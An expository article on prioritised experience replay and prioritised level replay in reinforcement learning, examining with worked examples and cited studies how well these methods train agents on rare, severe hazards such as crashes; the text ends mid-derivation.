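# Prioritised experience replay and prioritised level replay as ways of training on rare hazards

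## Replay, training levels and rare-event sampling

Prioritised experience replay (PER) and prioritised level replay (PLR) are methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. PER stores past steps and trains more often on those the program predicted badly. PLR keeps a list of past training environments and returns more often to those where the program seems to have most left to learn.

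Both methods were designed to speed up learning and raise scores, mostly in video games, but they also seem to address a safety problem. A self-driving car rarely meets its worst situations, so a learner that practises situations as often as they occur will hardly practise those at all. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique for estimating quantities that depend on rare events, deliberately draws the rare outcomes far more often than they would occur, then scales down the weight of each. Both replay methods only partly resemble importance sampling, and the part they lack matters for safety.

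### Agents, returns and the TD error

The learner in reinforcement learning is called an *agent*. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a next state. These four items make up one *transition*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. For example, a discount factor γ of 0.9 multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. Rewards can be negative, so a designer can penalise a crash and set the size of the penalty to reflect how bad the crash is.

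In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) built a testbed in which an agent searches a 25-by-25 grid for fifteen pieces of food while four enemies chase it. The reward is 0.4 for food, −1 for death and 0 for every other move. A step into a corridor may bring no immediate penalty but lead to death three moves later, so the agent needs to estimate what a state leads to. A learned function called the *critic* supplies that estimate, written V(s) for a state s.

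The critic does not have to wait for the end of a game to find out that it was wrong. After each transition it can compare its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made of the reward r that has just arrived and the discounted estimate for the next state s′. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the current state at 0.50. If the agent eats a piece of food and the critic values the next state at 0.30, then δ = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.17, and the critic raises its estimate a little. If an enemy catches the agent instead, the game ends, so there is no future value to add and δ = −1 − 0.50 = −1.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops from 0.50 to 0.35, which is still positive even though the agent has just died in that state. The estimate turns negative only after the fourth such death.

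### Storing experience and ordering the updates

Early agents used each transition once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others involve damage. He proposed *experience replay*, in which the agent stores its transitions and presents them to the learning algorithm again. One death replayed four times could then replace the four deaths above. Replay clearly sped up learning in Lin's grid, though in one of his two studies the agents without it had nearly caught up after 300 training environments. Faster learning did not make the agents safe. Lin's best agent, which had replay and two demonstration games to learn from, died to an enemy in 31.9% of 8,000 new grids and ran out of energy in another 28.2%.

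Lin also identified two problems with replay. Old experience may do harm if the laws of the environment have changed, and an agent can over-train on the experience it replays. For example, if an action brings a great penalty 80% of the time and no penalty the other 20%, an agent that has just had the lucky outcome and trains on it many times will come to believe that the action is harmless. As a partial safeguard, Lin replayed between four and twelve games after each new one, picked at random from the last hundred with a preference for recent ones. This scheme did not favour games in which something important had happened.

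The same was true of the Deep Q-Network, the Atari-playing agent that made replay standard in work with large neural networks. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes how that agent kept its last million transitions in a *replay buffer* and drew batches of 32 uniformly at random, using each transition about eight times. If one transition in 10,000 is a crash, the buffer holds about a hundred crashes, and roughly one batch in 300 includes one. If one transition in ten million is a crash, the buffer contains no crashes about nine times out of ten, and in those cases no rule for drawing from it will help.

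The idea of ordering updates by usefulness is older than PER. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) applied it to agents that keep a model of their world, in the form of a running count of how often each state has led to each other state. The shorter conference version, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the algorithm. After each observation, it recomputes the value of the state the agent has just left. If that value has changed, the algorithm queues every state known to lead there, with a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the estimated probability of that transition. It then recomputes the value of the highest-priority state and continues backward in the same way until the queue is empty or it reaches its step limit. A surprising observation therefore quickly updates the values of the states that came before it, while an unsurprising one requires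 almost no computation.

On ten random problems of 500 states each, prioritised sweeping had an average prediction error of 0.021 after 300 seconds of computing, compared with 0.079 for plain TD learning and 0.23 for re-solving the whole model after every observation. In a maze of 4,528 states, it needed 59,000 observations to reach near-optimal decisions, while the best competing method needed 245,000. When Moore and Atkeson made half of the requested moves go astray at random, the gap narrowed to 200,000 against 310,000.

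Prioritised sweeping, the model-based ancestor of PER, weights a change in a state's value by the probability of reaching that state. If a state leads to disaster once in 10,000 visits, and the critic's estimate of the disaster's value has just fallen by 1, the state before it gets a priority of only 0.0001. PER works without a model and has no such factor. It bases priority on the error of the stored crash transition, which is about 1, so rarity matters only because the buffer holds few such transitions. PER therefore gives a rare crash much more prominence than prioritised sweeping does, but it gives the same prominence to any other rare surprise.

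### Levels and regret

Many training environments are programs that build a new instance from a number called the seed. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) calls each instance a *level*. A level might be a single maze, one combination of starting positions and target for a robot arm that stacks blocks, or one stretch of road in one kind of weather for a driving agent.

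Here, a *hazard* is a state or level that is rare and has severe consequences if the agent handles it badly. A hazard can be rare because its level seldom comes up, as with black ice, or because the event seldom happens within a common level, as with a burst tyre on an ordinary road. A method that selects levels can help a lot with the first kind but less with the second.

Choosing among levels requires a measure of how badly the agent is doing on each. Low return is a poor measure because on some levels no policy can get a high return. *Regret* corrects for this by subtracting the current policy's return from the best return achievable on the level. If the best achievable average return on an icy bend is 10 and the agent averages −40, the regret is 50. If a wall blocks the only road, and both the best achievable return and the agent's return are 0, the regret is 0 and the agent has nothing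 to learn. Regret is also 0 on a level decided entirely by a coin toss, since both returns are averages over the toss.

The best achievable return on an unfamiliar level is unknown, so every practical method uses a proxy. PAIRED, which generates its own levels, trains a second agent and uses the gap between the two agents' returns. The original version of PLR scores a level by the size of the agent's TD errors on it.

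### Rare-event importance sampling

Suppose we want the average of some quantity h(x), such as the cost of a journey, when outcomes x follow a true distribution f. If nearly all of the cost comes from outcomes that almost never happen, simulating journeys from f is hopelessly slow. Importance sampling draws from another distribution g, the *proposal*, under which those outcomes are common. The justification takes one line:

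mean of h under f = Σ h(x) f(x) = Σ h(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x) = mean of h · f/g under g

This step only multiplies and divides by g(x), which is valid as long as g gives some chance to every outcome that contributes to the mean. The ratio f/g is the *importance weight*.

Suppose a crash has a true probability of 0.0001, and a simulator produces it with probability 0.1. Each sampled crash then counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and each uneventful run counts as 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. In 10,000 runs at the natural rate, we would expect one crash, and more than a third of the time we would see none. In 10,000 runs of the altered simulator, we would expect about 1,000 crashes, each weighted by 0.001, which add up to 1 crash in 10,000 runs and match the true probability. The typical error of that estimate is about 3%. Sampling at the natural rate would need about 11 million runs to be as accurate.

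Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The problem arises when the proposal distribution makes an important outcome rarer than it really is. That outcome then has a huge weight, and it dominates the estimate on the few occasions when it is sampled. Someone who raises the rate of the crashes they have thought of may unintentionally lower the rate of others.

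In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) applied importance sampling of this kind to the critic. They considered events such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and assumed a simulator in which the probability of the event can be set. The simulator produces the event at a raised rate, and the learner multiplies the reward and the discounted next estimate by the importance weight before computing its TD error as usual. They proved that the critic's estimates converge to the true values of the policy being evaluated.

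Under their rule for choosing the raised rate, the simulator should produce the rare event in proportion to its share of the state's value. If the crash above carries a penalty of 10,000, it contributes 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 to the average in absolute terms, and if everything else contributes 9, the right rate is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Rarity alone does not raise the rate; the event must also have large consequences. Frank and colleagues include this in their definition of a rare event, which requires that it make a large difference to the value of at least one state.

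Rare-event sampling requires that the user know the event's true probability and be able to set its probability in the simulator. The event must also occur regardless of what the agent does, which is true of a gust of wind but not of most car crashes, since they depend on the driving.

PER closely resembles this method in form. It draws some transitions more often than their natural share and multiplies their updates by an importance weight to compensate. However, the altered simulator produced about 1,000 new crashes, each with its own speed and road surface, whereas PER draws again from a buffer whose contents Schaul and colleagues take as given. Ten distinct crashes therefore stay ten however often the agent replays them. If one crash in ten involves ice, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten does, and then the agent will learn nothing about ice from ten thousand replays. Replay can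 still help the agent learn more from those ten crashes without wrecking another car, which matters a good deal when the car is real.

PLR lies between the two. It uses past experience to decide where to gather new experience, which is why Jiang and colleagues call it a forward-looking variation of PER. When PLR replays a level with an icy bend, the agent drives the same bend again with its current policy, and may leave the road in a way it never has before. New bends are added only when PLR samples a level the agent has not yet seen instead of replaying an old one.

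### Danger, difficulty and chance

Prediction error is not a reliable sign of danger. A large error can come from a real hazard, but it can also come from chance or from a skill that is hard to learn and harmless to lack. We therefore need to know which of these prioritisation selects.

Jiang and colleagues designed PLR to find difficult levels. They reason that errors are highest on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the critic can't predict the outcome reliably. An example is a maze with one more room than the agent can manage. Practising on it is an excellent way to improve at mazes, but the level is difficult without being dangerous, since getting lost in it harms nobody.

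Chance is more troublesome, as Lin's example shows. Suppose the action brings a penalty of 1 four times in five and nothing otherwise, and the critic has learned the correct average, −0.8. Each penalty then produces an error of −0.2, and each lucky escape an error of +0.8. These errors are *irreducible*, since the critic is already right and further training won't shrink them. If the agent replays transitions in proportion to the size of the error, the lucky escapes make up a fifth of what happened but half of what it replays. Prioritising by error therefore produces the very mistake Lin warned against. PER's importance weights are meant to undo such distortions. The priority itself, though, ignores whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and favours whichever outcome is less common. This helps when the uncommon outcome is the crash but does harm when it is the escape.

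The TD error can also be small where the agent keeps failing. If the agent dies every time it enters a certain corridor, and the critic has learned to predict this, the reward and the estimate are both −1 and the TD error is zero. Jiang and colleagues observe that levels far beyond the agent's ability likewise produce low errors, because the agent fails them steadily. For teaching mazes they consider this an advantage, since the agent is not ready for those levels. For hazards it is the worst case, because the critic predicts the disaster perfectly and the policy does nothing to avoid it. Regret would still be large in the corridor if some policy could get through it alive.

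## Sampling stored transitions by prediction error

The most direct way to favour surprising experience is to record the TD error of every stored transition and always replay the one with the largest. Schaul and colleagues tried this greedy rule first and found it fragile. A transition with a small error on its first visit may never be replayed, even if the critic's estimate for it later becomes badly wrong. A freak outcome can produce a large error and be replayed first. Errors also shrink slowly in a neural network, so the agent keeps training on the same few transitions and overfits to them. PER samples transitions at random, favouring those with larger errors but giving every transition some chance of being replayed.

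### How PER draws a batch

Each transition i in the buffer has a priority p_i. A new transition has no recorded error, so PER gives it the highest priority that any transition has had so far, which makes an early replay likely. PER then draws transition i with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0, all transitions are equally likely to be sampled. At α = 1, doubling a transition's priority doubles its chance of being sampled, and at α = 0.6 it raises that chance by about half.

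There are two ways to set the priority p_i. The *proportional* version uses p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where ε is a small constant that ensures transitions with zero error can still be drawn. The *rank-based* version sorts the buffer by the size of the error, largest first, and sets p_i = 1/rank(i), so the priorities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on.

The agent computes the current TD error of each transition in the batch it has drawn. It stores the absolute values of these errors as the new priorities, then scales each error by an importance weight and uses the results to update the critic. All other priorities stay as they were, because recomputing a million errors after every update would take too much computation. Most priorities in the buffer are therefore out of date, and the oldest belong to the transitions that the agent replays least.

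The Atari agents drew eight stored transitions for every new one, so if nearly every new transition gets an early replay, about one draw in eight is a first replay, whatever the transition contains. Early replay matters for a crash that has just happened, because under uniform replay from a buffer of a million transitions, its first replay would come on average 125,000 steps later.

Drawing transitions from a buffer of a million would be slow if the program had to add up all their priorities each time. The proportional version avoids this with a *sum-tree*, a binary tree whose leaves hold the priorities and whose every other node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. Suppose four leaves hold 4, 1, 2 and 3. The two nodes above them hold 5 and 5, and the root holds 10. The program picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 6.5. This is more than the 5 in the left node, so the program subtracts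 5 and goes right with 1.5. That is less than the 2 in the left leaf there, so it draws the third transition. With a million transitions, a draw takes about 20 such steps, and changing a priority requires updating only the sums above it. For a batch of 32, the program divides the total into 32 equal ranges and picks one random number from each.

The rank-based version needs a sorted list, which takes a lot of computation to maintain. Schaul and colleagues used a roughly sorted list instead and fully re-sorted it only once every million steps. Using this list added 2% to 4% to the running time.

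### Ten crashes in a buffer of 100,000

Suppose a buffer of 100,000 transitions holds 10 crashes with a TD error of 10, 10,000 noisy transitions (from a randomly flickering sensor, for example) with an error of 1, and 89,990 ordinary ones with an error of 0.1. With proportional priorities and α = 0.6, each crash has a sampling mass of 10^0.6 = 3.98, each noisy transition 1, and each ordinary one 0.25, so the group totals are about 40, 10,000 and 22,600. The table gives each group's share of the draws under this and three other settings. The α values in the second and fourth settings, 0.6 and 0.7, are the ones Schaul and colleagues chose for Atari.

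| Transitions | Uniform replay | Proportional, α = 0.6 | Proportional, α = 1 | Rank-based, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crashes, error 10 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.52% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 noisy, error 1 | 10% | 31% | 52% | 45% |
| 89,990 ordinary, error 0.1 | 90% | 69% | 47% | 51% |

At the usual setting, the agent replays crashes twelve times as often as under uniform replay, or about once every 26 batches instead of every 313. But each batch also contains about ten noisy transitions, so the agent replays about 250 of them for every crash. A higher α further increases how often crashes are replayed, but it also gives more than half of the draws to noise.

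Noisy transitions take up a growing share of the draws as training goes on, because learning reduces the other errors but not the noise. If the ordinary errors fall to 0.01, the noisy transitions make up about 64% of the draws. A user who wants PER to replay hazards more often therefore needs to know how large and how frequent the environment's irreducible errors are compared with the errors from hazards.

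The rank-based version does well here because the crashes occupy the top ten ranks, so every batch of 32 would include at least one. This holds only if the crashes have the largest errors in the buffer.

### The original experiments

Schaul and colleagues introduced the method with a toy problem called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent passes through a row of n states, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and only a full run of right actions earns the reward of 1. They filled the buffer with the transitions from every possible sequence of actions. This gives 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions, only one of which carries the reward. For n = 16, that is one in 131,070. They counted the updates the critic needed to get its average squared error below 0.001.

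Both versions of PER needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, by several orders of magnitude on the larger problems. An oracle that always chose the most useful transition in hindsight did better still. The result shows that a rare event can matter a great deal to learning and that TD errors can identify it. However, the problem suits PER unusually well, because it has no randomness, so no other transition keeps a high TD error for long, and because the experimenters had made sure that the rare event was in the buffer.

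Schaul and colleagues' closest test of rare cases used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and kept every image of 5 to 9, so the common digits outnumbered the rare ones by 100 to 1. They left the test set unchanged. They trained one network on uniform samples. They trained a second the same way but multiplied its errors on the rare digits by 100 to correct for the missing images. For a third, they sampled images in proportion to their last recorded error, without using any information about which digits were rare. The third network clearly outperformed the first and came close to the second.

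This is encouraging for hazards because nobody had to identify the rare cases in advance. But a handwritten digit has one correct label, so a large error nearly always meant there was something to learn. The experiment also used α = 1 and no importance weights, which is more aggressive prioritisation than the Atari agents used. The rare digits made up about 1% of the training images, which is still a hundred times the share of crashes in the example above.

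The main experiments, which established PER, used Atari games and compared it with Double DQN, a version of the Deep Q-Network that reduces its tendency to overestimate values. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, proportional PER raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and rank-based PER raised it to 113%. The proportional version beat the baseline in 42 games and matched its final median after 38% of the training time. These are average scores from games in which the agent often loses lives, so they don't measure how PER handles a disaster that happens once in a million steps.

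### How PER is used and rated now

PER is still standard in agents that learn to play Atari. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, list twelve leading algorithms on the Atari benchmark since PER appeared. Eleven use a replay buffer, and ten of those use PER. The exception, DreamerV3, samples uniformly because that is easier to implement, although its developers found that PER improved its scores. In experiments on ten Atari games and three small control tasks, Pleiss and colleagues also found that PER outperformed uniform replay, though their refinement of PER did better still. Researchers have also begun to apply PER to language models, for instance in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

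Uniform replay remains the usual choice in robotics and other continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces or angles. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested PER on simulated humanoid robots. It did about as well as uniform replay on 29 tasks trained one at a time. When one agent learned 20 tasks together, PER brought modest gains but took substantially more computing time. A much simpler rule that favours recent transitions did better in both settings.

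The difference may arise partly because many control agents have a separate network, the *actor*, which chooses the actions and learns from the critic's estimates. Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, argue that PER helps the critic but can mislead the actor, because it fills the batch with transitions for which the critic's estimates are poor, and the actor then learns from those estimates. With a hazard such as a crash, the actor would learn how to respond while the critic's estimates around the crash are still poor.

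Training a neural network on one state also changes its estimates for nearby states. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect on a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end. When the critic stored a separate value for each state, it learned the values faster with prioritised replay than with uniform replay. With a neural network, a simplified version of PER made the estimates worse early in training. Panahi and colleagues suggest that replaying the rewarding transition so often led the network to overestimate nearby states, which produced new errors and more replays. Full PER avoided this problem, but no prioritised method consistently beat uniform replay across their control tasks. If the chain ended in a crash instead, the network would presumably underestimate the safe states near it. The agent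 might then avoid a region where only one action is dangerous.

*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) tested replay on rare cases in a grid world where only 5% of 40,000 stored transitions came from a side room and the corridor leading out of it. The trained agent started in this rare region and had to reach a goal in the main room. It succeeded from 88.2% of starting points after uniform replay, 88.8% after PER, and 98.7% after replay with an informed sampler, which used knowledge of the layout to draw half of every batch from the rare region. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm sometimes had to push an object around an obstacle. Its success rates on this rare task were 49% with uniform replay, 51% with PER and 74% with the informed sampler. Extra practice on the rare cases helped a great deal, but prioritising by TD error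 provided hardly any; in the robot arm experiment, PER raised the rare task's share of the batches only from 6.9% to 8.4%.

Neither rare case was dangerous, but *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) includes a test with severe outcomes. An agent crosses a frozen lake, where 1% of its moves may go astray. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 300 for falling into a hole. Near the end of training, an agent with uniform replay reached the goal in 86% of evaluation runs, compared with 62% for an agent with PER.

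They also altered the rewards in five simplified Atari games so that 2% of the positive rewards came with a loss of 30, and raised the other positive rewards slightly to keep the average the same. PER did far worse than uniform replay in four of the games. In *Freeway*, its average return over training was 1.8, against 49.1 for uniform replay. These losses were the rarest and most extreme events in the buffer, but they came purely from chance, so the agent had nothing to learn from them.

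### Severity in the priority

The agent can respond to a danger in proportion to its severity only if the update reflects that severity. Several common design choices remove this information before the update.

Rank-based priorities depend only on the order of the errors, not their size. In the buffer of 100,000, if the designer raises the penalty for a crash until its error is 10,000 instead of 10, the crashes' share of the draws rises from 0.12% to 7.2% under proportional priorities. It stays at 3.9% under ranks, because the crashes were already at the top. If their error is instead 0.9, just below that of the 10,000 noisy transitions, the crashes rank behind all of these and get only 0.015% of the draws. Ranks are therefore a reasonable choice if crashes reliably cause the largest errors, but a poor one if many harmless transitions have slightly larger errors.

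Schaul and colleagues had expected the rank-based version to be at a disadvantage because it ignores the size of the errors, and were surprised that the two versions performed so similarly on Atari. They suspected that clipping was the reason. Their agents, like the original Deep Q-Network, clipped every reward and TD error to the range from −1 to 1, which left no large errors for the proportional version to use. If the priorities in the example come from clipped errors, a crash gets the same priority as a flickering sensor, and the crashes' share falls from 0.12% to 0.03%.

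Clipping was used because Atari scores differ so much between games that one learning rate can't suit them all. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that typical update sizes varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it.

But clipping rewards also changes the task. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a game whose rewards are all larger than 1, where a clipped agent learns to collect as many rewards as possible, regardless of their size. With clipped penalties, an agent likewise learns to minimise the number of accidents, regardless of their severity. Suppose one route always scrapes the kerb, at a penalty of 1, and another carries a 10% risk of a fatal collision, at a penalty of 10,000. The average rewards are −1 and −1,000 before clipping but −1 and −0.1 after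 it, so the agent chooses the route that risks a fatal collision. Changing which transitions are replayed can't fix this if the buffer holds only the clipped rewards.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes such an agent as "blind to large reward events" and names *Skiing* as one of the games that clipping can make impossible to solve. Consistent with this, Schaul and colleagues found that PER raised Double DQN's score in *Skiing* from 33% of the human level to only 44% with rank-based priorities and 38% with proportional priorities.

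A designer can keep reward clipping from erasing differences in severity by dividing all penalties by the largest. A fatal collision then has a penalty of 1 and a scrape 0.0001, but the agent will learn very little from scrapes. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two other methods, which leave the rewards unclipped. One rescales the critic's targets to a standard range, and the other passes them through a squashing function. Squashing preserves the order of outcomes but shrinks large errors relative to small ones, so it still removes some of the difference in severity.

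Clipping the TD error does harm even when the rewards are left unclipped. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof work through an example with a rare prize, and the same arithmetic applies to a rare penalty. Suppose an action brings a penalty of 100 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, so its true value is −1. With errors clipped to 1, the one bad outcome contributes a downward error of at most 1, while each of the other 99 contributes an upward error equal to the estimate's distance from zero. The estimate therefore settles at −1/99, or about −0.01, and would settle there even if the penalty were a million. An agent with this estimate would take the risk rather than accept a certain penalty of 0.5. Replaying the bad outcome more often doesn't help much. With α = 0.6, clipped errors as priorities and no importance weights, the estimate settles at about −0.06. The Huber loss, a common alternative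 to the squared error, limits large errors in the same way, so it is worth checking which loss the software uses when training on rare, severe penalties.

Even without clipping, a crash keeps its priority only while the critic's prediction error for it remains large. If each replay removes a tenth of the error, a crash that starts with an error of 10 is down to 0.1 after 44 replays. The ten crashes in the buffer above would then get 0.0077% of the draws, less than under uniform replay. This may be acceptable for an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value. Once its estimate for an action reflects the crash, it will choose another action if one has a higher estimate. But if every action it has learned about ends badly, or if a separate actor has not yet been updated to match the critic, the agent will keep crashing, as in the deadly corridor example.

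The agent can also forget what it has learned about a crash. Each update changes the whole network, so the estimate for the crash may drift while the agent trains on other things. PER doesn't update the crash's priority to reflect this drift until it next replays the crash. At eight draws per step, the agent replays each learned crash about once in 16,000 steps, or 4,000 batches. If the critic predicted the crash perfectly the last time, its priority falls to ε. With the value that Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof use, 0.000001, the agent would replay that crash about once in 130 million draws. The buffer replaces all its contents every 800,000 draws, so in practice the agent would never replay the crash again.

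The buffer also discards its oldest transitions first, including crashes, whatever their priority. As an agent becomes safer it adds fewer new crashes, so the buffer may eventually hold none, and the agent then has no examples to refresh what it learned from them. Schaul and colleagues suggest using priorities to decide what to keep as well as what to replay, and erasing transitions that the agent already predicts well. This would save memory in an Atari game, but crashes that the critic has learned to predict would be among the first transitions erased.

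## Correcting the sampling with annealed importance weights

A critic that trains on crashes twelve times as often as they happened will learn values for a world with too many crashes in it. To compensate, PER multiplies each TD error by an importance weight before the update. Schaul and colleagues define the weight as

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

Here N is the number of transitions in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. Uniform replay would draw each transition with probability 1/N, so N · P(i) is the ratio of transition i's replay rate to its rate under uniform replay. The exponent β sets how much the weight corrects for this difference. At β = 0 every weight is 1, so there is no correction. At β = 1 the weight is 1/(N · P(i)), so a transition that the agent replays twelve times as often as under uniform replay gets a twelfth of the update each time.

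Schaul and colleagues then divide all the weights by the largest one, so that a weight can shrink an update but never enlarge it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) report in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that OpenAI's Baselines library uses the largest weight in the whole buffer, while Google's Dopamine library uses the largest in the current batch.

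Both choices have a drawback. Suppose the buffer of 100,000 transitions described earlier also holds one that the critic predicts perfectly, with a priority of 0.000001. At β = 1 its weight is about 1,300. If the program searches the whole buffer for the largest weight, it divides all the other weights by 1,300, which would almost stop learning unless the optimiser rescales its steps. If it searches only the batch, the divisor changes from batch to batch and the correction is no longer exact. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that in the extreme case of a batch of one, the weight is always 1 and β has no effect.

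Schaul and colleagues strengthen the correction during training by raising β linearly to 1, from 0.4 in the proportional version and 0.5 in the rank-based version. They hypothesise that a small bias should do little harm until the estimates begin to settle, because the policy and the critic's targets keep changing for most of training. An early rank-based version had no weights and instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0, so that training ended with uniform replay. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* uses the same weights for language models and also raises β to 1.

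The starting value of β means little without the length of the schedule. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), a simulation study of a children's heart-ultrasound clinic, β rises by 0.0001 per update and reaches 1 after 6,000 updates. These updates take about 9 of the 30,000 training episodes, so nearly all of the training uses full correction.

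### The influence a transition keeps

A transition's influence on the critic depends on how often the agent replays it and on the weight it gets each time. Relative to uniform replay, the product is

N · P(i) × (N · P(i))^(−β) = (N · P(i))^(1−β)

Dividing all the weights by one fixed number changes the size of the updates but not the ratios between them. The table shows the formula's results for the 100,000-transition buffer, with proportional priorities and α = 0.6.

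| Transitions | Influence at β = 0 | Influence at β = 0.4 | Influence at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crashes, error 10 | 12.2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 noisy, error 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 89,990 ordinary, error 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1 |

At the start of the usual schedule, the weights already remove more than half of the crashes' extra influence. The rank-based version replays the top-ranked crash about 970 times as often as uniform replay would, but at β = 0.5 the crash has only about 31 times the influence. At β = 1, a crash counts for exactly as much as it would under uniform replay. Someone who adopts PER to make the critic give more weight to crashes therefore loses that effect by the end of training.

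Schaul and colleagues compared no correction with full correction (β = 1 throughout) on a few Atari games, using the rank-based version. With full correction, the agents learned more slowly at first, but they were less likely to settle early on a poor policy and sometimes ended with better scores. On average, they also did better than agents with uniform replay.

The uncorrected and fully corrected agents differed in step size as well as in weights. Prioritised batches contain more large errors and so produce larger updates, and Schaul and colleagues cut the step size to a quarter of the baseline's for the uncorrected agents. They kept the baseline's step size for the fully corrected agents, but used the quartered step in the main experiments, where β rose to 1. A smaller step can't replace the weights, because it slows all learning equally and leaves the ratios in the table unchanged.

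### A rare loss under partial correction

Suppose an action returns −100 once in 1,000 times and 1 otherwise, and the episode ends either way. Its true value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899. A safe alternative always returns 0.5, so an agent that maximises its average return should take the risk. Assume the buffer holds the two outcomes in exactly these proportions, all priorities are up to date, and the critic minimises the squared error without clipping.

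If the critic's estimate is q, each good outcome pulls it up with an error of 1 − q, and each loss pulls it down with an error of 100 + q. PER draws a transition at a rate proportional to its error to the power α, and the weight is proportional to the error to the power −αβ. The update is proportional to the error itself. Multiplying these three gives the error to the power k = 1 + α(1 − β). The buffer holds 999 good outcomes for every loss, so the estimate settles where

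(100 + q)^k = 999 (1 − q)^k

With α = 0.6, the solution is about −0.33 at β = 0, 0.37 at β = 0.4, and 0.899 at β = 1. The agent is therefore cautious early in training and starts taking the risk when q passes 0.5, at a β of about 0.5. If β rises from 0.4 to 1, this happens about a sixth of the way through training, provided the estimate keeps up with β. An agent tested for safety before that point would be more cautious than the finished one.

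Uncorrected replay thus acts as risk aversion that nobody has specified. An estimate of −0.33 would be correct if the loss happened 13 times in 1,000, and an estimate of 0.37 if it happened 6 times. The rarer the loss, the more its frequency is exaggerated. At β = 0, PER treats a loss that happens once in 100 times as about 5 times as frequent as it is, and one that happens once in 10,000 times as about 32 times as frequent. With only two outcomes, the severity of the loss doesn't affect this factor, so the frequency of a scrape is exaggerated as much as that of an equally rare fatal collision.

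The same mechanism makes an agent take bad risks when the rare outcome is a large reward. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested this with a choice between a safe action that always returns 2 and a risky one that returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The risky action returns 1 on average. By the same calculation, PER with α = 0.6 should value it at 5.4 when β is 0, 3.3 when β is 0.4, about 2 when β is 0.7, and 1 when β is 1.

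The agents behaved accordingly. With β held fixed, their average return over training was 1.00 at β = 0 and 1.02 at β = 0.4, which is what an agent earns by nearly always gambling. It rose to 1.71 at β = 0.7, where the two actions should look about equally good to the agent, and to 1.98 at β = 1. When β increased from 0.4 to 1 during training, the average was 1.59, and every agent had learned to choose the safe action by the end.

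With full correction, the agent again learns to maximise average return, even if that means accepting a small chance of a large loss. If the designer does not want the agent to accept that chance, the reward should penalise the loss more heavily. In the example with the rare loss, raising the penalty from 100 to 500 lowers the action's true value to 0.499. A fully corrected critic will then rank it just below the safe action, and the designer can state and defend the penalty that led to this ranking. Leaving β below 1 would also make the agent more cautious, but how much more would depend on how rare each loss is, and the agent would also be drawn to rare prizes.

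### Smaller steps and steadier gradients

If full correction gives every transition the influence it has under uniform replay, prioritising can still help the agent learn the same values more efficiently. One gain is that the agent learns from a crash in many small steps. With an error of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, one uniform replay of a crash moves the estimate by 1. Fully corrected PER replays the crashes in the example buffer twelve times as often, and the first replay moves the estimate by about 0.08.

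Schaul and colleagues explain that this suits neural networks because the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of an update, is reliable only close to the network's current settings. One large step can therefore disrupt what the network has already learned. With twelve smaller steps, the agent recomputes the gradient before each one.

Another gain is lower variance. Each batch gives a random estimate of the average gradient over the buffer, and learning is faster when that estimate varies less. Lahire, Geist and Rachelson (2022), in *Large Batch Experience Replay*, derive the sampling rule that makes it vary least. Let g_i be the size of the gradient for transition i. With full correction, the weighted gradient has size g_i / (N · P(i)), and its average is the same under every sampling rule. Its variance therefore depends only on its average squared size:

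Σ P(i) · [g_i / (N · P(i))]² = (1/N²) Σ g_i² / P(i)

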